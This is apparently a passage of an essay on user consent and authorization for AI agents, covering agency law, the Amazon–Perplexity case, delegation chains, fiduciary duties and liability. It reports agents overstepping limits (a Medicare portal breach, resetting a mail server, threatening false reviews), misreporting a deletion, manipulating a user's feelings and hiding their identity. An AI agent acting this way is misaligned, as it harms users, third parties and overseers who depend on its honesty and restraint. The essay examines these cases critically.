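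For the Lisbon trip, this would mean a plan and perhaps two requests. The agent would show the user the email to her colleague before sending it. Later, on the airline's payment page, it would tell her that she can't get a refund if the wedding moves. She could read both requests in under a minute, much less time than she would need to approve every search and every field on the airline's form. If she refuses the email, the agent might still move the meeting in the shared calendar, which would notify her colleague anyway. The first request should therefore also let her forbid the agent to contact anyone at her office by any means.

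## What can a user's consent not cover?

Even if the user reads the agent's plan and both of its requests, understands them completely, and agrees, the agent could still act wrongly on her behalf. Some of what it does isn't hers to permit, and some of it may go beyond what she agreed to.

### Other people's claims

Suppose a friend emails a user a wedding invitation and, in the same thread, tells her in confidence about a miscarriage. The user can waive her own objection to an AI agent reading the thread, but not her friend's.

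The friend's grounds for objecting are less clear. She chose to send the message, and people who write to a busy executive know that a secretary may open the letter. If the agent only looks for the date and keeps nothing else, she has little to complain about. But she has a serious complaint if the agent mentions the miscarriage to the hotel, or if the provider uses the thread to train its next model. The user had no right to pass the story on to strangers, so she couldn't authorize an agent to do it.

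This suggests that a user can let an agent do with other people's messages only what she could properly do with them herself. Even that may allow too much, because the friend was trusting one reader who would forget most of her mail, while an agent could search fifteen years of letters in minutes and compile a file on everyone who wrote them.

People who want to give users a right to send agents to websites accept some limit of this kind. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that websites should usually admit agents that act for their users, but they count third parties' privacy as a legitimate reason to restrict them. The right that Zhang and Xu (2026) defend in *Delegation Rights* doesn't protect an agent that exposes other people's data outside its task. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exempts what people do with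 data for purely personal purposes, but it doesn't exempt the companies that provide the means to process that data. The friend might therefore have a legal complaint against the agent's provider but not against the user.

When a user gives an agent access to her inbox, other people's claims usually only narrow the permission. Her consent validly lets the agent read her mail, but it doesn't cover every use of what her friends wrote.

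Sometimes a user can't authorize an agent's action because only someone else can permit it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A breach can be wrong even if it does little harm, just as someone who breaks into an office and takes nothing has still broken in. The person who set the agent's task could not have authorized the breach, whatever the task was, because access to the portal wasn't theirs to give. The delay was also wrong, because for about three months the government couldn't object or check what had happened.

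### Amazon and Perplexity

A shopping website is a harder case. The user is allowed to use her account, but the company that runs the site may not want her to send software in her place.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet hid its identity, put customers' data at risk, and made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied on its blog that Amazon was denying people the right to have an assistant act for them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*.

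Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a forty-year-old US law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that it entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On her reading, an agent needs permission from both. Stays kept the order from ever taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*

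On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. The anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without permission, so the judges asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, they understood Comet to run on the user's own machine and request pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that its user accesses the site. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

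EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically right. The ruling is also narrow, as the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says this was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to agents. A court might rule differently on an agent that ran on its provider's servers and logged in from there.

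The ruling didn't oblige Amazon to let agents in. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and it has since relied on them. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Because the ruling depended on how the product works, new evidence about those servers could matter a great deal. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

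People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that unauthorized agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Most of those customers presumably agreed by clicking past the conditions, so their consent to Amazon's terms was no better informed than their consent to the agent's. But if Amazon has the right to decide who uses its site, its refusal is valid even if no customer has read or agreed to it. What customers agreed to does affect whether a user who sends an agent anyway has broken a promise of her own.

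The ruling makes that question less remote. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, whose comments appear with McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, since they are the ones accessing the site. A user who successfully argues that the agent's visit is her own may then be held responsible for it.

### Should there be a right to send an agent?

If Amazon may exclude agents, the user's permission is still valid between her and her provider, but it doesn't give the agent access to Amazon's store. Pattison and colleagues propose changing the law so that anyone who may use a service would ordinarily be free to use it through an authenticated agent.

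Some argue that a person acting for another needs no entitlement of their own. When a relative decides for an unconscious patient, the relative exercises the patient's authority, and a hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient. They say the same of an agent that buys a kettle, which only exercises its user's right to buy one. The user's choice of browser shouldn't matter to a website's owner, and on this view the agent is just another way of using the site.

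The medical comparison is weaker than it looks because the relative steps in for a patient who can't decide, while a user can buy the kettle herself if Amazon turns her agent away. The time and convenience she loses matter, but she can still speak for herself.

A more awkward objection is that companies often forbid customers to share an account with another person. Pattison and colleagues answer that another person might otherwise have paid for the service, whereas an AI agent has no use of its own for Amazon's services. That is true of the agent, but the company behind it may want something from Amazon. Amazon accuses Muse of scraping account data and apparently storing customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Pattison and colleagues would say that an agent exceeds its authority if it collects training data for its provider, but Amazon can't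 easily tell from outside whether an agent is doing that.

Pattison and colleagues therefore want agents to identify themselves. Amazon complains that neither Comet nor Muse does so. This seems to me the best part of its case, because a human assistant who phones a shop for someone else normally says so, and a provider that claims to be exercising the customer's authority has little reason to hide it, except that agents that identify themselves are easier to block. Pattison and colleagues would therefore also require that a website's restrictions address a concrete risk, use the mildest measure that works, and do more good than harm.

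Some of Amazon's complaints meet that standard better than others. Some website operators say that an agent may create twenty times as much traffic as a person would for the same request, which could justify a limit on speed. Mishandled passwords could justify security requirements. A ban is much harder to justify on the grounds that agents skip Amazon's product recommendations, since customers are free to ignore those anyway. Amazon compares agents with food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that advertises shopping at Amazon as part of its product better than it fits the user, because a restaurant that stays off the apps will usually still let a customer send her brother to collect dinner.

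Goldman thinks that if courts enforce every website's rules against agents, people will have to check those rules before doing ordinary things online. But Goldman also thinks websites need some power to keep out hostile software, and will claim more of it than they need.

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to ask who should decide whether a user's agent may access a website. In the model, the user, the provider and the website each invest before they know how they will divide the benefits. The user sets up her routines, the provider adapts its agent to the site, and the website pays for security. If the website can block the agent at will, it can wait until the others have invested and then demand a large share of the benefits, so they invest too little. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the provider bears only part of the harm its agent might do to others, so it spends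 too little on safety.

Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents. A website couldn't turn away a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still refuse one that failed the standard. To qualify, an agent would have to show, among other things, that its user had authorized it, that she could revoke the permission, and that auditors could check its actions. In their simulations, certification wastes less value than giving either side full control, though they describe the simulations as illustrations rather than estimates of any real dispute. Much would also depend on who ran the certification. Still, it is a sensible compromise, because the user's permission would be necessary for certification but not enough on its own to give her agent access to the site.

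### What the agent may take her to mean

Even where nobody else objects, the user has authorized only some actions. Agency law, which governs brokers, employees and others who act for someone else, has a test for what an agent is authorized to do. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, an agent has "actual authority" for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the other person has said or done, that she wants him to do it. This authority includes minor steps that the job requires. He has to interpret her instructions as a sensible person in his position would, given everything he knows about the situation.

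Strictly speaking, this law doesn't apply to software. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant. But we can easily adapt the test by asking what a sensible human assistant with the same information would have thought the user wanted.

Suppose the Lisbon hotel charges the user twice and she tells her agent to "sort out the hotel". The agent may write to ask for a refund. If it threatens to post false reviews until the hotel pays, it exceeds its authority, even if the threat works and her instruction didn't forbid it. A vague instruction leaves the agent some choice of means, but it doesn't authorize every means that would work.

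The test applies when the agent acts. If the agent has read a message from the friend saying that the wedding has moved to June, it can no longer reasonably believe that the user wants a flight in May. It therefore no longer has the authority to book one, even though she hasn't withdrawn her instruction and may not have seen the message.

Actual authority differs from consent because it depends on what the agent had good reason to think the user wanted, rather than on what she had in mind. Suppose she has often asked the agent to move meetings with colleagues, and it emails one she has quarrelled with and would have hated it to contact. A human assistant who didn't know about the quarrel would have acted within his authority in sending that email, but by the stricter analysis of consent, she never agreed to it.

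The law's answer seems fair to a human assistant, who can't keep interrupting his employer and shouldn't have to guess at secret quarrels. An AI agent deserves less leeway because it can ask with almost no effort. If it could easily have asked the user about an act she might seriously mind, assuming that she probably wanted it is a poor excuse.

An act beyond the agent's authority doesn't make the rest of the job unauthorized. If the agent books the flight properly and then opens a credit card in the user's name, she has authorized the flight but not the card. She can approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but generally only if she knows the important facts. If she is pleased with a note that lists only the flight and hotel bookings, she hasn't ratified an email the agent left out of it.

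The user may still be bound by what the agent promised, even if it exceeded its authority. If her own conduct gave the hotel good reason to believe that the agent could make the booking, agency law may hold her to it under the doctrine of apparent authority.

### Permission that passes through several agents

The user told the assistant to spend less than 900 euros, not to contact anyone at her office, and not to sign her up for anything. The assistant may hand part of the trip to a travel company's agent, with the request "two nights in Lisbon, hotel under 400 euros". That agent then asks another agent for the "cheapest central room, Friday and Saturday". The last agent finds that the cheapest rate is for members of a loyalty scheme, so it enrols her.

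Each agent did roughly what the one before it had asked. Checking only the last instruction would therefore reveal no problem, even though the user had ruled out exactly this. It makes more sense to trace the authority back to her. No agent in the chain can pass on more permission than it received, so her restriction still applies even if an agent fails to pass it on.

Under agency law, an agent also needs authority to appoint a subagent, which can follow from the nature of the job. Most people would expect a travel assistant to use a booking service. They would be less likely to expect an assistant that reads their medical letters to send those letters to another company's agent for a summary. If the assistant has no authority to involve the second company, the user has not permitted anything that company's agent does with the letters, however carefully it follows instructions. Where passing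 the work on is part of the job, the chain of delegation only limits what the later agents may do.

Pattison and colleagues point to technical standards that could create a record linking each agent to its user. These standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect, already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The record could include a spending limit of 400 euros for a hotel, which a website could check before taking the money. It would be much less suited to an instruction like "nothing I'd be embarrassed to explain to my sister". Such imprecise wishes are also the most likely to get lost as agents summarise the job for each other.

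### Defaults, pressure and persuasion

A user may understand a permission perfectly and still not have given it freely. If the permission is on by default, she may not have given it at all. A patient who consents by not protesting at a nurse's syringe can see what is about to happen, but a user who has never opened the settings page may have no idea that the provider has turned on payments by default. Leaving that setting on authorizes payments only if she knows about it. If she does know and can easily turn it off, the default is no worse than any other offer she accepts by doing nothing.

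A lack of alternatives seldom invalidates consent by itself. Pattison and colleagues fear that large platforms will shut out rival agents and steer people towards their own. A customer who wanted a shopping agent would then have to use the platform's, on its terms. That would be bad for competition, but she could still shop without one, so nobody would be forcing her to use an agent. But if her bank closed its branches and its website and dealt only with agents, she could hardly refuse to use one, and the bank couldn't defend harsh terms by saying she had chosen them.

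If a firm requires a worker to let an agent read her company mailbox, her consent may hardly matter, because the mailbox is the firm's and the firm can usually authorize access itself. But the firm needs her consent to connect the agent to her personal phone. If it gets that consent by threatening to dismiss her, the consent is invalid even on the narrow definition of coercion, at least if the firm has no right to make the demand.

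The agent can also influence the user's choice, because it often writes the request she has to answer. "Only two seats left at this price" is useful if it is true, and fraud if the agent made it up. Most cases of persuasion will be less clear. An agent that has read the user's mail may know that she feels guilty about missing her friend's last birthday, and could mention the friend's disappointment whenever she hesitates over a fare. Even if every sentence were true, a provider that designed its agent to find and exploit such feelings would be trying to bypass her judgment, and it shouldn't be able to rely on her "yes".

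If an agent deceives or manipulates a user into making a purchase, her consent to that purchase is invalid. This doesn't invalidate her other permissions, though she might reasonably want to withdraw them too. Ordinary recommendations are harmless by comparison, and advice is much of the reason to use an agent.

### Withdrawing when it is too late

In agency law, a person can end an agent's authority to act for her at any time, even if she promised not to. Her decision takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but outsiders who haven't heard may still be able to hold her to what the agent does next. With AI agents, a "stop" command therefore has to reach every agent in the chain. If only the user's assistant stops, the travel company's agent may still book the room after she has withdrawn her permission.

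A user can withdraw consent only for what the agent hasn't yet done. If the agent pays for a flight at 2:01 and the user changes her mind at 2:02, the purchase was still authorized. An action's being permanent therefore doesn't defeat or narrow a valid authorization, but it does remove a safeguard, because the user can't reverse a bad decision. Surgeons have to make sure of a patient's consent before they cut because he can't stop the effects later, as he could by giving up a course of tablets halfway. For the same reason, an agent should get a clearer and more specific "yes" before it does something permanent than before it drafts a letter.

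Permanent actions also differ in whether anyone can make up for them. Someone can repay the user for a wasted fare, but no one can make the hotel's staff forget what the agent told them about her friend's miscarriage. The friend never gave permission for that, so had none to withdraw.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a user's flight by a day. It has cancelled the old booking but not yet paid for the new one when the user, alarmed by a message she doesn't understand, presses "stop". She probably wanted things left as they were before the agent started, but now she has no flight. The agent could avoid this by holding a seat on the new flight before cancelling the old one. If it can't hold a seat, it should warn her, before it cancels, that she won't be able to stop it safely for the next few minutes.

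## What can make delegation legitimate where consent falls short?

Few people who hire a lawyer can follow what she does for them. A client signs papers he has only skimmed and may not know why she files one motion rather than another, yet hardly anyone thinks she acts without proper permission. The law governs how she may treat him, so he doesn't have to rely only on his own understanding. Similar protections might make up for some of what a user doesn't understand about an AI agent.

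### Loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers owe what the law calls fiduciary duties, which require them to put the interests of the person they serve above their own. Cheong and colleagues summarise these duties as they appear in the Restatement (Third) of Agency. A person who acts for a client must

- act solely for her, and serve others as well only if everyone involved gives informed consent;
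- take no secret commission or other hidden profit;
- keep her information confidential;
- tell her the facts she would want to know;
- work with the care and skill normal in his trade;
- stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions.

If he breaks one of these duties, he has to pay for the harm, and he may have to hand over whatever he gained.

These duties let people rely on choices they can't check. A woman buying her first flat can't judge most of what her broker does, but she can sue him if he secretly takes money from the seller, because that breaks his duty to her. If the provider of the Lisbon agent owed its user the same duties, it couldn't take a hidden commission from the hotel. It would also have to tell the user about the refund terms and the email to her colleague, however little she knew about software.

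Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't meet these duties, mainly because too many companies influence what an agent does. These include the trainer, the developer, the host that sets policies for the agent's use, and the providers of tools such as the hotel search. The user has no contract with most of them. A human broker may also work for a firm with its own interests, but his client can see that he does. The firm can only give him instructions, whereas training shapes how the model chooses.

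Outsiders can divide an agent's loyalty too. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, which Cheong and colleagues cite, an impostor gained administrator access to a system by copying the owner's display name. Other agents in the tests failed at candour and care. One told a researcher it had deleted some names that were still in the text it was working from. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. A court can usually work out what a competent broker would have done from licensing exams, professional codes and earlier cases, but there is no settled standard for what a competent AI agent would do.

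This is a strong argument against treating the software as a fiduciary, but a weaker one against placing fiduciary duties on companies. In 2015 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for technology companies that hold personal data. Cheong and colleagues think the idea suited social media platforms badly, because a platform serves many users with conflicting interests and few of them delegate tasks to it. Users do delegate tasks to agents. Financial law already places duties on both advisory firms and the people who work for them, and a legislature could similarly divide duties among the companies behind an agent.

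Undivided loyalty would also be dangerous, because an agent that cared only about its user's interests might help her defraud the hotel. A provider needs to keep some rules that she can't switch off. Lawyers likewise may not help a client commit fraud. A provider's safety rules are therefore compatible with loyalty to the user, unlike a hidden commission.

For now, Cheong and colleagues want companies to tell users plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries. That would correct a false belief about whom the agent serves, but it would leave users with nothing to rely on. A provider could do better if it promised in its contract to be loyal to the user on particular tasks, for example by taking no payment from any business its agent books with.

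Even a perfectly loyal provider would need the user's permission to start acting for her. An agency relationship arises only when one person shows that she wants another to act for her, he agrees, and she keeps the right to control him.

### Good results

If an AI agent could reliably manage a user's pension better than she could, judged by everything that matters to her, insisting on her permission might seem fussy.

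The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems to support this thought. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer relies mainly on what *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) calls the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is legitimate if a person follows the reasons that already apply to her better by obeying its directions than by deciding for herself. For Raz, a legitimate authority's direction replaces her own reasons for and against the act, so she doesn't weigh it alongside them.

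Raz adds two conditions. The authority must base its directions on the person's own reasons, which would rule out a pension agent that favours its provider's funds. Getting the right answer must also matter more than deciding for oneself. An agent might write a better speech for the Lisbon wedding than the user could, but her friend presumably wants one she wrote herself.

Consent has only a small role in Raz's theory. It can express a person's attitude to an authority, and in marginal cases it can decide whether the authority is legitimate, but it can't normally make an authority legitimate if the other conditions fail. Raz also treats reasons as facts, so they can apply to someone who doesn't know about them. An agent could in principle follow the reasons that apply to a user better than she does, even if she would deny it.

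However, Raz is explaining when a person has a duty to follow someone's directions, whereas an AI agent spends its user's money without directing her to do anything. Even if her neighbour is a brilliant investor and she might do much better by following his advice, he has no right to log into her account and move her savings into a better fund. If he does, he has taken a decision that belonged to her, even if she ends up richer, because consent settles who decides as well as whether the decision is likely to be a good one.

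*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* makes a similar point about governments, arguing that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A council of experts might write better tax laws than an elected parliament, but that wouldn't give it the right to pass them. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which is about the power AI systems exercise over people, similarly separates whether a decision was justified from whether the right party made it and whether that party followed a proper procedure.

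That work also considers an objection from medicine. Most patients would choose a more effective treatment that doctors can't explain over a less effective one that they can. This is a fair reason to doubt that people always need explanations. But researchers can test the unexplained treatment in randomised trials, and patients usually have good reason to believe that their doctors want them to recover. Someone choosing a pension agent may have neither assurance. Patients also still decide whether to take the treatment, so the example shows that evidence of good results can replace an explanation, but not that it can replace consent.

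Raz later required that people be able to know an authority is legitimate. In a 2006 passage that Kirby quotes, he writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable". People don't have to investigate, but a reasonable investigation must be able to establish that the authority meets the conditions for legitimacy. The investigation should be more thorough when more is at stake. For a pension agent, this might require independent figures on how it has performed for people with similar savings and plans. Those figures are hard to collect if the provider replaces the model every few months.

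Philosophers disagree about this requirement. Placani criticises it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and Kirby argues that it creates a dilemma for Raz. If he keeps the requirement, a person who obeys an authority still relies on her own judgment about whom to follow. If he drops it, his theory can support a government that promotes what is truly good for its citizens even when they disagree, which he also wants. A company selling an AI agent has much less claim than a government to override what its customers believe, so the requirement seems right for AI agents.

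Raz's thesis helps explain why a user who has delegated a task can sensibly leave the details alone. Lange (2025) takes a different view of deference about what to believe. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, he argues that people should treat a reliable AI system's output as one reason among their others instead of a replacement for them, partly so that they stay engaged and keep their expertise. This is good advice for someone choosing a pension strategy, but it suits booking cheap flights less well, because a user who weighs every fare again saves very little work.

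### Automated review

In Anthropic's test, automated review stopped most of the dangerous commands, while professional testers let most of them through. If automated review protects people's files so much better than their own approval clicks do, those clicks are hard to defend as a safety measure.

But blocking harmful actions doesn't mean the user has authorized the rest. Software that blocks commands likely to wipe a disk may let an agent buy a lounge pass, because the purchase isn't dangerous, even though the user never agreed to it. Software can also check each action against the user's instructions. An action that fits them is authorized, but its authority comes from the instructions, not the check. When the instruction is as vague as "arrange a trip", the software has to guess what the user meant, as the agent did.

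Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, reaches a similar conclusion. Delegation is legitimate, on this account, only if

- the user has authorized it and can change or revoke it;
- it has clear limits;
- she can work out what the agent did and why;
- she can interrupt, revise or refuse what it does;
- she keeps the practical abilities she needs to supervise it.

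Oversight can't make up for missing authorization, and Mateescu denies that people authorize delegation just by using a product or accepting its general terms. The conditions come from a survey of concerns in the literature rather than from a single principle, so they don't determine how to weigh one against another. A user who saves hours by letting an agent run unattended will understand less of what it did, and she may reasonably think the time saved is worth it.

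A user can, however, make the review part of what she authorizes. A shop owner might tell her bookkeeper to pay any invoice that the accountant has approved. In the same way, a user could tell her agent to take any step that passes the software's review. She would need to know what the software checks for, roughly how often it misses something, and what it doesn't check for. For example, software that screens for destructive commands won't flag a flight that leaves on the Sabbath.

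Someone also has to be accountable for the standards the software applies. A provider that sets its own standards has a reason to let doubtful actions through, since customers complain about interruptions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked US Senate leaders in September to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits.

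Lawmakers are considering who should check AI systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three American proposals, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. A White House task force has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

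These audits concern whole models, and no auditor will check an individual action such as a booking in Lisbon. But auditors could test the software that checks such actions. They could plant harmful or unwanted actions in an agent's work, including some that only a minority of users would mind, and publish how many the software missed. The provider would then be responsible for each failure and the auditor for the quality of the test.

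### Records of who permitted what

When an AI agent tries to pay for a hotel room, the hotel can't easily tell whether a customer sent it or what she allowed it to spend. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that would let the hotel verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that she has granted the permissions it needs. A cryptographic signature would link the credential to her identity, so that nobody could forge it or alter it undetected.

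A credential can also restrict what the agent does. The booking service would hold the user's card and enforce her spending limit, so she wouldn't have to trust the model to keep to it. She could give the agent one credential for work and another for private life, and services would reject an attempt to use office documents on a personal form.

The credential could also carry warnings about the agent. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs into a patient portal but can't process video. It bases a diagnosis on the written notes alone, missing a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

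Consent fixed in a credential can become out of date. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out that agents can take actions nobody listed when the user granted access. They treat delegation more like a contract, with conditions that software checks at each request. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network, or edit proposals but not budgets. These checks handle changed circumstances better than a fixed list does, but they apply only the conditions somebody thought to write. Ibrahim and Li tested their system's logic and speed, not whether people could write sensible conditions for it.

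None of this shows that the user understood what she permitted. A hospital can prove that a patient signed a consent form without proving that he read it. Similarly, a user may click "allow" for the eightieth time in an afternoon without looking, and even a flawless record would show only that she clicked. The provider could even use that record against her in a dispute, as proof that she agreed.

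Records are more useful when they also cover the companies involved. According to Cheong and colleagues, existing logs help engineers find faults but are not good enough to establish legal responsibility. They want records to show which company influenced each stage and to note whenever a provider's rules or incentives override the user's request. An investigator could then find out whether a commission had affected the choice of hotel, which the user could not learn from her confirmation email.

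### Making developers pay

When an AI agent does damage, the person who used it often can't do much to prevent a repeat. The developer can retrain the model, restrict its tools or test it for longer, so there is a good case for making the developer bear more of the cost. Punishing the agent would achieve nothing, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, states that an AI model can't bear legal responsibility. It also bars developers from using the defence that their model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

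Existing law makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues think this rule fits AI agents poorly, because courts apply it by asking about human failings that AI agents don't have, such as getting drunk or running private errands on company time. Drunkenness can fall within the scope of a sailor's job, for instance, but not a truck driver's. Cheong and colleagues still accept the rule's underlying idea that whoever can best manage a risk should pay for the harm it causes.

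Proving fault is difficult when several companies shape an agent. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a harmful booking resulted from careless testing, a risk the developer knew about and ignored, or a deliberate trade-off to avoid something worse. Two legal rules would help. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would allow this along the whole chain of companies behind a leading AI model.

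The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious liability regime. If an agent broke into a company's computers while looking for a discount, the company could seek payment from the developer without showing what the user had authorized. As they describe it, the clause protects third parties, so it wouldn't obviously help the user who lost her own fare. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, though the government would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

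Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would remove some of the obstacles facing outsiders who want to sue an AI developer (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In Europe, calls for liability rules have revived since a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some US senators want both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. Liability for users makes sense when they deliberately misuse a model, but it would be unfair to someone whose agent did something she could not have foreseen.

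The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful inventions. LawAI, a research institute, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is somewhat incomplete, because developers would bear the full cost of the harm but collect only part of the benefit. An agent that saves a million people an afternoon each is worth far more to them than they pay for it. Still, if developers don't pay for the harm, the cost falls on people like the hotel owner, who may never have wanted to deal with an agent.

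Making a provider liable for an agent's mistakes can reduce how much a user needs to understand before she agrees, but it doesn't authorize an act she never agreed to. Someone who borrows a car without asking and pays for the scratch has still taken it without permission. If the provider has to refund any fare the agent buys by mistake, a user can delegate the booking without learning much about fares. But no refund would make up for the agent telling the hotel about her friend's miscarriage, so a provider can't use compensation as a reason to explain less about how the agent handles private messages.

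### Is this paternalism?

Some of these protections could be paternalistic, meaning they would take decisions away from the user for her own good. A cautious reviewer might block a last-minute fare she badly wanted. A law might stop her from giving up her right to sue in exchange for a cheaper agent. Adults are generally free to take risks with their own money, and it would be strange to defend users' consent with measures that override it.

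*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) suggests that a user may override a machine's refusal if the command would be unsafe for her, but not if it would be unsafe for the surroundings. This is sensible, since only the risk to herself is hers to take. The scheme would also let users override refusals of illegal actions, which seems far too permissive. A broker has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction, and he is responsible for the harm if he does.

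The user would override a safety refusal by stating that she has the authority to do so and accepts liability. This is another act of consent, which people could click through as they do approval prompts, so it should be required rarely and include a statement of what she could lose. Once she has understood that, the provider has little justification for stopping her from buying her own ticket.

A ban on waivers is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would bar developers from using liability waivers or forcing people into private arbitration (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill targets catastrophic harm, and most victims of such harm would never have signed a waiver, so the ban is barely paternalistic there. When the harm is only a wasted air fare, a user might reasonably prefer a lower price to a right to sue. But providers would probably put the waiver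 in terms that hardly anyone reads, so few users would know they had made that bargain. A law could allow the waiver only as a separate choice with its own price.

Mateescu's condition about keeping practical abilities also needs to be applied with care. It would be absurd to make people book their own flights occasionally to stay in practice. Forgetting how to check a pension statement is worse than forgetting how to book a flight, because the user can no longer notice that her agent is failing her. The provider should make it easy for her to check the statement and take over from the agent, without requiring her to do either.

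The charge of paternalism applies only where the user could have chosen otherwise. She must consent before a loyal agent can serve her, a reviewer can apply her instructions, or a credential can record her permissions, and she can usually decline the whole arrangement. Audits and liability to outsiders don't depend on her permission, and she has no right to waive them. If an agent passes on a friend's secret, the developer may owe the friend compensation, regardless of what the user agreed to when she linked her inbox.
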